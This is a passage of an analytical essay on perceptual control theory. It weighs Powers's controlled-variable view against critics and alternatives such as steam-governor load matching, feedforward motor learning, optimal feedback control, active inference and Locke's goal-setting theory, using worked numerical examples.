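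At the end of his 1978 paper, Powers argues that psychologists should look for the input that all the many causes of an action disturb, and stop looking for similarities among the causes themselves. For the driver, gradients, headwinds and trailers have little in common as stimuli. A researcher who measured her response to each could end up with three separate laws, one in degrees, one in miles an hour of wind and one in kilograms.

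Control of speed replaces the three laws with one. With the loop gain of 20 from the original example, the driver presses the pedal 4 millimetres further for a hill that would slow the car by 21 miles an hour, 2 millimetres further for a headwind that would slow it by 10.5, and 6 millimetres further for both together. If a roof box would slow the car by 5.25 miles an hour, the researcher can predict 1 extra millimetre even if the driver has never carried one. The researcher still needs the physics of the car to work out how much each of these would affect its speed.

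Powers goes too far when he says that all possible causes disturb the controlled input. A driver who hears an ambulance behind her may ease off the pedal because the siren has changed her reference value for speed, even though nothing has disturbed the speed itself. Knowing that she controls her speed helps explain how she slows down, but not why a siren makes her do it.

### Does a governor hold speed or match steam to load?

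In his 2025 paper, Weinberger returns to the steam-engine governor, which he had used in an earlier reply to Kennaway. He thinks the governor is better understood as matching the supply of steam to the load, and argues that most writers misdescribe it when they say it keeps the engine's speed constant.

His argument starts with the engine's speed not being constant. When the arms that work the steam valve are at rest at an angle θ and the engine turns at speed ω, gravity and the length of the arms fix the product ω²·cos θ. For the arms to drop from 35 degrees to 30 and let in more steam, the speed has to fall by nearly 3 per cent. If the speed stayed exactly the same under a heavier load, the arms would not move and the valve would not let in more steam.

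The match between steam and load, by contrast, is exact once the engine has settled. In the standard equation, the engine's rotational inertia times its acceleration equals the torque from the steam minus the torque from the load:

I·ω′ = P₁ − P

At a steady speed the acceleration ω′ is zero, so the steam torque P₁ must equal the load torque P. Weinberger concludes that feedback through speed is a means of making steam depend on load. He regards the small variation in speed as incidental to this role, but accepts that a limited range of speeds is desirable and that both functions matter.

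He also uses the governor to distinguish control from intervention. Suppose someone couples the engine to a much more powerful machine that holds it at exactly 100 revolutions a minute. The arms no longer move when the load changes, so the steam supply no longer follows the load. The intervention that fixes the controlled variable has stopped the governor from working, because the governor works only if the speed is free to vary.

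This corrects the idea that control means making a variable constant by any available means. The correction also applies to integrating controllers, such as those Weinberger mentions in cruise control. They leave no lasting error, but they need a temporary error to change their output, so holding the speed fixed from outside would disable them too.

But matching steam torque to load does not by itself show how well a governor works. Suppose an engine runs at 100 revolutions a minute with a load of 10 units, and its governor adds 2 units of steam torque for every revolution a minute the engine loses. If the load rises to 12, the engine settles at 99 and the steam torque is 12. With a governor a tenth as sensitive, the steam torque also rises to 12, but the engine slows to 90. Both governors match steam to load exactly, but the first is more useful to a mill owner because it keeps the looms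 running at nearly the same speed.

A different disturbance shows why the controlled variable is still needed. Suppose someone changes a pulley so that the governor's spindle turns 10 per cent faster at any given engine speed. The arms rise, the valve closes a little, and the engine slows by about 9 per cent, which returns the spindle to its old speed. If the load torque is the same as before, so is the steam torque. The matching description is true before and after the change, but it doesn't predict the slower engine. Someone who knows that the governor controls the speed of its spindle can predict it.

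Powers's argument about unlike disturbances applies here too. An extra loom, a drop in boiler pressure and a stiff bearing all slow the engine, and the governor opens the valve for each. One could also say, as Weinberger would, that each upsets the balance of torques, but the governor responds to speed and has no separate way to sense torque, which is why the pulley can make it set the valve wrongly.

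The two descriptions are useful for different purposes. Knowing that steam follows load helps someone plan how much coal a mill will need. Looking for the variable the governor controls helps them find out what it responds to, or why its valve has just moved. Weinberger extends his argument to body temperature and blood pressure, which the body adjusts to meet changing and expected needs. The larger system matters more in those cases.

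### What, how and why

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. The boiler attendant, whose supervisor wants the pressure at 300, shows the difference.

| Question | Answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What is he controlling? | The reading on the gauge | Disturb the pressure, then make the gauge read wrongly, and see what he corrects |
| By what mechanism? | His eyes, nerves and hand, acting on the burner | Measure his gain and delays, and study the parts |
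| Why at 300? | The supervisor wants enough pressure to run the machines | Find out what would make the supervisor choose another value |

Naming the controlled variable identifies what he is doing but specifies little about the mechanism, because an automatic regulator could keep the same gauge at 300 with quite different parts. It does narrow the possibilities, since any mechanism must respond to the gauge and affect the burner.

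The Test does not reveal the reason for the value. Suppose that a second factory also keeps its pressure at 300, but only because its old boiler is unsafe above that. The Test would give the same results in both factories, because the gauge and the burner would behave the same way. But the first supervisor would have a reason to lower the setting if both factories bought machines that needed only 250, and the second would have a reason to raise it if both bought stronger boilers.

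In Yin's account, which follows Powers, an investigator asks "why" by going up a hierarchy of control systems and "how" by going down it. The reason for one reference value is then often another controlled variable. For example, the supervisor sets the pressure to keep the machines running, and an investigator could test that too by changing how much pressure the machines need.

The fielder's answer fits the same scheme. He wants to catch the ball, and he gets to it by controlling some optical variable. If the umpire stops play while the ball is in the air, the fielder may stop running even though the ball's image is still accelerating. He can still control the image, but he no longer has a reason to. "To catch the ball" and "to keep the optical acceleration at zero" are therefore answers at different levels, and both can be right.

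The series of reasons must end somewhere, and Yin ends it with what Ashby called essential variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, which an animal must control to stay alive. A higher control system need not have set their reference values, so those values must be explained by evolution or by what keeps the organism going. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, take the second approach. They treat goals as temporary states towards which an animal's sensing and movement tend, and derive the standards for success and failure from how the organism maintains itself.

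An account of this kind addresses whether the reference value is good for the animal, which the value alone does not show. A system that held blood sugar steady at a harmful level would pass the Test as well as a healthy one would.

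## Where does the description fail or need something more?

Naming a controlled variable explains an action only if the action can still respond to that variable, and delays in the feedback loop limit when it can. The body has minutes to correct a fall in blood sugar, but a glance to one side takes less than a tenth of a second, too short for the brain to use what the eye sees during the movement.

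### Delay and gain

Kennaway adds a delay to his integrating controller by letting the output affect the input only after a time λ:

do/dt = k(r − p)

p(t) = o(t − λ) + d(t)

He reports that this loop is stable only if k is below about 1/λ, because a late correction can push the cursor the wrong way. The output of an integrating controller already lags a quarter of a cycle behind the error. If the cursor swings once every 4λ, the delay adds another quarter, so the correction arrives half a cycle late. The cursor is then on the other side of the mark, and the correction pushes it further out. At that frequency the correction is 2kλ/π times as large as the error. If this ratio is more than 1, each swing is larger than the last, so the exact limit is k = π/(2λ).

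With a delay of 0.2 seconds, k has to stay below 7.9 per second. Kennaway's original value of 100 would need a delay of less than 0.016 seconds. The table shows the size of the cursor's swings as a multiple of what it would be if nobody touched the handle.

| Disturbance | k = 2.5 per second | k = 5 per second |
|---|---|---|
| One swing every 20 seconds | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| One swing every 5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.26 |
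| One swing a second | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Doubling the gain halves the error from slow disturbances but nearly doubles the error from the fastest disturbance, which the person would do better to ignore. Moore (2016), in *PCT and Beyond*, describes the common engineering remedy of adding a term proportional to the error's rate of change. This term reduces overshoot, but it cannot respond to an error the system has not yet sensed.

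### Movements that finish before feedback arrives

A thrower cannot correct a ball that has left her hand, but she can use the miss to correct her next throw. Suppose she sees how far the ball missed and corrects her next throw by K times that distance. Each throw then multiplies the miss by 1 − K, so she gets closer as long as K is between 0 and 2. The landing place is a controlled variable only over a series of throws, so something else must guide her arm during each one.

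The description may also need a command that the brain prepares in advance. The best-known evidence comes from people who reach for targets while holding a robot arm that pushes the hand sideways, harder the faster the hand moves. The hand's path is bent at first and becomes straighter with practice. If the robot then stops pushing without warning, the path bends the other way. Suppose the force would push the hand 3 centimetres off course before feedback can act, and practice reduces this to half a centimetre. The person must have learned to add a push that moves the hand 2.5 centimetres in the opposite direction, which takes it off course by that amount when the robot's force is absent. *Generalization in Adaptation to Stable and Unstable Dynamics* uses a learned feedforward model to reproduce such after-effects in simulated reaches of 12 centimetres that last 300 milliseconds.

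A controller that responded only to the present error would have no after-effect, because once the force is removed there is no error to correct. *Learning to push and learning to move* makes the same comparison for a person who has adapted to pressing on a soft surface with 5 newtons when the surface suddenly becomes rigid. In a model with a learned movement command, the force after half a second is twice what the person intended. An ideal controller of force would not have needed to adapt to the soft surface, so it would press on the rigid one with the intended force.

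According to *Adaptive Feedback Control in Human Reaching Adaptation to Force Fields*, the usual explanation is that the difference between expected and actual sensations recalibrates an internal model, a neural mechanism that can simulate the consequences of an action.

Aimed movement also survives the loss of sensation from the limb. In the late 1970s, Andres Polit and Emilio Bizzi trained monkeys to point a forearm at a light without seeing the arm, and then cut the arm's sensory nerves. The monkeys still pointed accurately, even when a motor displaced the arm just before the movement began. A common explanation is that opposing muscles act like springs, and the brain sets where the arm will come to rest by adjusting the balance between them. On this account, the arm is more like the ball in a bowl than the driver, because it settles at its resting point without its position being sensed.

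Supporters of perceptual control theory reply that other loops are responsible. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* (Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues, 2016) summarises the proposed hierarchy, in which a higher system acts only by changing the reference of the system below it. A low-level loop that senses muscle length can be much faster than one that depends on vision. A higher loop might perceive how straight each reach was and adjust the references it sends down for the next reach. The adjusted references remain when the robot's force disappears, so this account also predicts an after-effect.

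The loop may even be internal. The brain could use a copy of its own command to estimate where the eye is, and stop the movement when the estimate reaches the target. This is a large concession, because such a loop controls a prediction and cannot detect a disturbance that the prediction leaves out. Moore, who builds on Powers's theory, says the theory has tended to treat perception as a fairly simple series of transformations and has overlooked generative models, which predict the sensations that a given state of the world would produce.

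Experiments can separate these possibilities if they interfere with a movement while it is in progress.

| Interference | If the person controls a sensed position | If the person controls an internal estimate | If the brain only issues a prepared command |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unexpected load on the limb | Correction after the loop's delay | No correction | No correction by the brain |
| Loss of sensation from the limb | Control fails | Little change | Little change |
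| A change to the copy of the command | Little change | The movement stops in the wrong place | Little change |

Muscles are springy and resist a load without help from the brain, which complicates the first row. The monkeys' accurate pointing is evidence against a loop that depends on sensation from the arm, at least for that simple, practised movement.

Feedback and prediction are also hard to separate in time. In *A Very Fast Time Scale of Human Motor Adaptation*, people reached through a point two-thirds of the way to the goal. When a force disturbed the hand before that point, the rest of the same reach showed an after-effect in the opposite direction. The paper interprets this as an update of the internal model within a single movement. A higher loop that adjusts references would have to be equally fast to explain the result.

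### Minimising a cost

Optimal feedback control replaces the set value with a criterion for judging actions over time. Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory*, describe it as a search for the sequence of actions that best meets this criterion. One criterion for reaching movements is low total jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which produces smooth paths.

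In the simplest case, the cost leads back to a controlled variable. Suppose the subject in the tracking task dislikes both distance from the mark and effort:

cost = q(p − r)² + c·o²

Here q and c are the weights of the two terms. With p = F·o + d, the cost is lowest when:

o = qF(r − d)/(c + qF²)

This equals the output of the proportional controller with gain G = qF/c. If q is 30 times c and F is 1, a disturbance of 10 leaves the cursor at 0.32, as before. The controlled variable is then the quantity whose deviation is penalized, and the gain shows how much deviation matters compared with effort.

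The two descriptions make different predictions when the apparatus changes. If the effect of each unit of handle movement doubles, a controller with a fixed gain of 30 leaves the cursor at 0.16. The cost-minimiser doubles its gain once it has learned the new F, because effort now achieves more, and leaves the cursor at 0.08. The handle settles at almost the same place (−4.92 and −4.96), so an experimenter would have to measure the cursor to tell them apart.

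A quantity that a person minimises over a whole movement may not correspond to any controlled variable. Suppose someone pushes a person's hand halfway through a reach. She should return to her planned path if she is keeping her hand on it, but if she is minimising jerk, she should take a new smooth path from wherever her hand is now. When she is minimising jerk, only the end point has a set value. Total jerk has none, because she makes it as small as the situation allows, and the push raises that minimum. The Test would correctly identify the end point but would not reveal why she took that path.

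*Beyond reward prediction errors* extends Powers's complaint about Wiener's diagram to accounts of this kind, including Todorov and Jordan's, because these accounts treat the reference as an external input. This criticism is fair for some diagrams, but the calculation above is the same wherever r comes from.

Many models of optimal control estimate the state of the world first and then choose an action as if the estimate were correct. Baltieri and Buckley point out that this separation is optimal only under strict conditions, such as linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. The estimator also needs an accurate copy of each motor command to discount the effects of the person's own actions, and researchers disagree about whether the nervous system provides one.

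### Controlling predicted sensations

Active inference, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does not use this copy. It treats both perception and action as ways to reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensations. A person can change her predictions or act to make them come true. Stephan and colleagues note that active inference shares Powers's idea that control is hierarchical and directed at sensory input, though it did not grow directly out of his work.

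The goal is a distribution of preferred states instead of a single reference, as Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein (2024), in *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*, explain. If the distribution is a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation σ, the surprise at a sensation p is:

surprise = (p − r)²/2σ² + a constant

The mean therefore acts as the reference value, and a given deviation adds more surprise when the curve is narrower. If the preferred body temperature is 37 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, a temperature of 35 adds 8 units of surprise. With a standard deviation of 1, it adds 2.

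Other distributions have no single reference. Someone who is equally comfortable anywhere between 19 and 23 degrees will ignore small changes within that range and oppose changes that would take the room outside it. An experimenter who tried only small disturbances near 21 would conclude that this person doesn't control the temperature.

The agent also acts on predictions of future states, so it controls a predicted sensation, much as the predictive fielder controls a predicted gap. It also values information. A driver who suspects that her speedometer is stuck might speed up briefly to see whether the needle moves. Going above 60 miles an hour would look like poor control, but it helps her control her speed afterwards.

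If goals are a kind of prediction, a cold person could apparently remove the prediction error by expecting to be cold. In Stephan and colleagues' equation, the change in a belief is proportional to the prediction error times the precision of the incoming signal, divided by the precision of the belief. A very precise expectation therefore hardly changes, so the person has to act to remove the error. Murray-Smith and colleagues instead keep preferences separate from the model that predicts what will happen. Either way, to predict behaviour, a researcher has to specify which expectations act as goals, which is much the same task as finding the controlled variables.

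### Targets that move in advance

Bodily regulation often begins before any error occurs. Stephan and colleagues define allostasis as a change in the predictions that determine the body's set values. For example, the body can temporarily raise its set values for blood pressure and stress hormones when it prepares to fight or flee. On their account, these lower-level values change to protect a higher-level one, the body's safety.

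Fever shows how an observer can detect a changed reference. A runner with a body temperature of 38 degrees sweats, whereas someone at the start of a fever may shiver at that temperature and keep shivering until she reaches 39. The error has opposite signs in the two people because their references differ.

Some early actions involve no change in the reference. Someone who puts on a coat before going out into the cold is using feedforward, and her preferred temperature may be unchanged. If she finds the front door locked, she will soon feel too warm and take the coat off, whereas she would keep it on if her preferred temperature had risen. Both cases still involve a controlled variable, but an observer can't explain when she acts without knowing what she expects.

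Stephan and colleagues argue that such anticipation requires an internal model, and cite a theorem of Roger Conant and Ashby. It states that any regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it regulates. This doesn't show that every regulator contains a model that predicts its surroundings. Cruise control works without predictions, but some error remains because it responds to a hill only after the car's speed has changed. In the body, the error caused by such a delay can be fatal.

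They also suggest what may happen when regulation keeps failing. In the simple loop, an error that never disappears keeps the output high. They propose a further system that monitors how well the brain controls the body. In their theory, persistent failure first leads to fatigue, which may help a person by making her rest, and later to a general belief that she lacks control, which leads to depression. The theory makes predictions for brain imaging but is not an established result.

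### Can a moving reference explain anything?

Once the reference can change, a critic may reasonably ask whether any behaviour could contradict the theory. The equation o = G(r − p) can be rearranged as:

r(t) = p(t) + o(t)/G

For any record of input and output, and any gain, this formula gives a reference that makes the equation exactly true. It works even for a brick on the accelerator. The pedal stays still and the car slows down on every hill, so the formula gives a reference speed that is lower on hills, as if the brick intended to go slower there.

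Kennaway accepts that an organism's reference is somewhere inside it and may be hard to discover. The Test can still refute a claim about a controlled variable if the investigator commits to the variable and the expected effect of each disturbance before looking at the results. The investigator also has to fix the reference by instruction, measure it beforehand, or make the disturbances independent of any change in it. Finally, the investigator has to state how fast and how strong the disturbances can be before control should fail.

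Suppose a coin toss decides whether a hidden device pushes a car forwards or backwards. Each push would change the speed by 10 miles an hour if the driver didn't oppose it. In ten trials, the speed changes by the full 10 miles an hour in the direction of the push every time. The driver could be controlling her speed only if her reference happened to move with the push in every trial. If her reference was equally likely to move either way regardless of the coin, the chance of it matching even the direction of all ten pushes is 1 in 1,024.

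A defender could say instead that she felt each push and decided to accept the new speed. But then she opposed none of the pushes, so by definition she wasn't controlling her speed.

The general theory, that all behaviour controls some perception, is harder to refute, because after each failure its supporters can propose another variable. It would lose support if investigators kept finding accurate, useful actions that didn't depend on any perception they could block or disturb. Fast movements are the most promising place to look for such actions. If supporters explain these cases by proposing an internal loop, they need to specify what signal it uses and what would disrupt it.

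### Do people create discrepancies?

Edwin Locke, a psychologist who studies goals at work, thinks control theory leaves out half of motivation. His main objection in *Goal Theory vs. Control Theory* (Locke, 1991) is that people create a discrepancy by setting a goal before they reduce it. He quotes the psychologist Albert Bandura, who observes that people who reach a standard generally set a higher one. Locke argues that if removing discrepancies were the main motive, the easiest solution would be to lower the goal to match past performance, or to have no goals at all.

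In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), Bandura and Locke describe motivation as two processes that work together. People proactively create discrepancies by adopting challenges, and reactively reduce them by meeting those challenges.

People do set goals above their past performance. Participants in an experiment reported in *Prevalence and prediction of positive discrepancy creation* often did so when choosing how many problems to attempt on each of four intellectual tasks, even after long experience with the tasks. The paper usefully distinguishes goal-driven from performance-driven discrepancies. Someone who has just solved 10 problems and aims for 12 may have raised her goal from 10, or may have kept a goal of 12 while her performance fell.

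Control theorists reply that a higher system can create an error in a lower one while reducing its own. Suppose a runner's best time for 10 kilometres is 50 minutes, and she wants to improve by a minute a month. She aims for 49 minutes and reaches it. If she then kept the same goal, she would stop improving, so she lowers the target to 48. This creates an error in her running time but prevents one in her rate of improvement.

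Locke knows this reply and says it only moves the problem back a step. He asks why there would be a hierarchy of goals at all if reducing tension is the ultimate aim. The question assumes a control system aims for zero error by any means. But a thermostat doesn't turn down its own setting when the room is cold, because nothing in the loop connects the error to the setting. It controls the temperature, and the error disappears as a result. Lowering the goal would be a shortcut only for a system that controlled its own error.

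Locke is right, however, that the reply is too easy if the theorist can invent whatever higher goal is needed. The runner's higher goal might be steady improvement, or it might be qualifying for a race that requires 45 minutes. She should keep setting harder targets after reaching 45 if her goal is improvement, but if it is the race she should stop at 45, or at 47 if the organisers relax the requirement. An investigator who specifies the higher variable in advance can test it by changing the requirement.

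The explanation also needs to cover failure. Locke notes that people who fall short may change their strategy, ask for help, give up or deny that there is a problem. A control theorist would expect people to vary their actions to reach the same result, but giving up and denial don't achieve it. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald, 2025) identifies self-efficacy, a person's belief in her own ability, as a central link between a discrepancy and the change in the next goal. A control model could include this belief, but the simple loop doesn't predict its influence.

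Locke also complains that a later version of control theory borrowed most of its content. He counts 15 hypotheses in a 1989 paper by Howard Klein that came from goal-setting theory and eight that came from expectancy theory. The approach would be distinctive if its hypotheses identified a variable that people will defend against disturbances, but the examples Locke gives, such as the hypothesis that difficult goals lead to better performance, do not.

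### Choices, reasons and social conduct

Jeffrey Vancouver, who studies work motivation, has made one of the more specific attempts to apply control theory to thinking. He expects someone who overestimates how well she is doing to make less effort, just as the driver slowed down when the faulty speedometer read too high. *Response to Bandura* uses the code-breaking game Mastermind as its main example. Players who were more confident on average did better (a correlation of 0.54), but when the same player became more confident, her performance tended to get worse. Vancouver suspected that confident players believed they had already thought enough about the clues. In one study, he and his colleagues counted the logical errors that would result from too little thought.

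Bandura objected that Vancouver's studies never measured the discrepancy itself. Vancouver replied that much of this process is unconscious, so asking people about it might not help, and that few studies of the deeper workings of the mind measure every step. Even the goals were hard to measure. Players' stated goals seemed to follow the scores they expected, so the researchers dropped that measure from later studies. *The depth of history and explanation as benefit and bane* (Vancouver, 2005) attributes the wider dispute to confusion about the history of control theory and about levels of explanation. That confusion may be part of the problem, but distinguishing the levels more clearly would not supply the missing measurements. Vancouver's studies did not apply the equivalent of the Test to a player's sense of having thought enough.

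The claims go well beyond what has been measured. *To Mix or Not To Mix* states that the same process of negative feedback maintains body temperature, satisfaction with a relationship and progress in a career. Researchers can ask people to rate their satisfaction, but they don't know how much a quarrel would lower the rating if neither partner responded, so they can't tell how much of that effect the couple has cancelled.

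Repeated choices would be easier to study, because an experimenter could measure a variable and disturb it by a known amount. If a person spends about £20 a day on food, an experimenter could raise the price of her lunch by £4 and see whether she spends £4 less on dinner. A decision to turn down a job happens once, so the Test can't be applied to it unless the person faces similar offers again.

Reasons can also suggest what to test. Suppose a guest who has promised to arrive at six meets heavy traffic. She switches to the motorway, which is faster, and when that fails, she phones her host to say she will be late. The call does not change when she arrives, so her arrival time cannot be the only thing she controls. She may want to avoid keeping her host waiting. If the host replies that dinner is not until eight, and she returns to the slower, prettier road, this explanation gains some support.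 It is still a guess based on one evening, and other explanations would fit, such as a dislike of the motorway.

In speech, researchers can measure a social variable continuously. People raise their voices in noisy rooms, which helps keep their words audible. If the noise rises by 10 decibels and a speaker raises her voice by 5, she has cancelled half the disturbance, and the loop gain is 1. Experimenters could test whether she is controlling how loud she sounds to herself or how well her listener understands her. They could muffle her voice in her own ears, or have the listener signal that he can hear her clearly.
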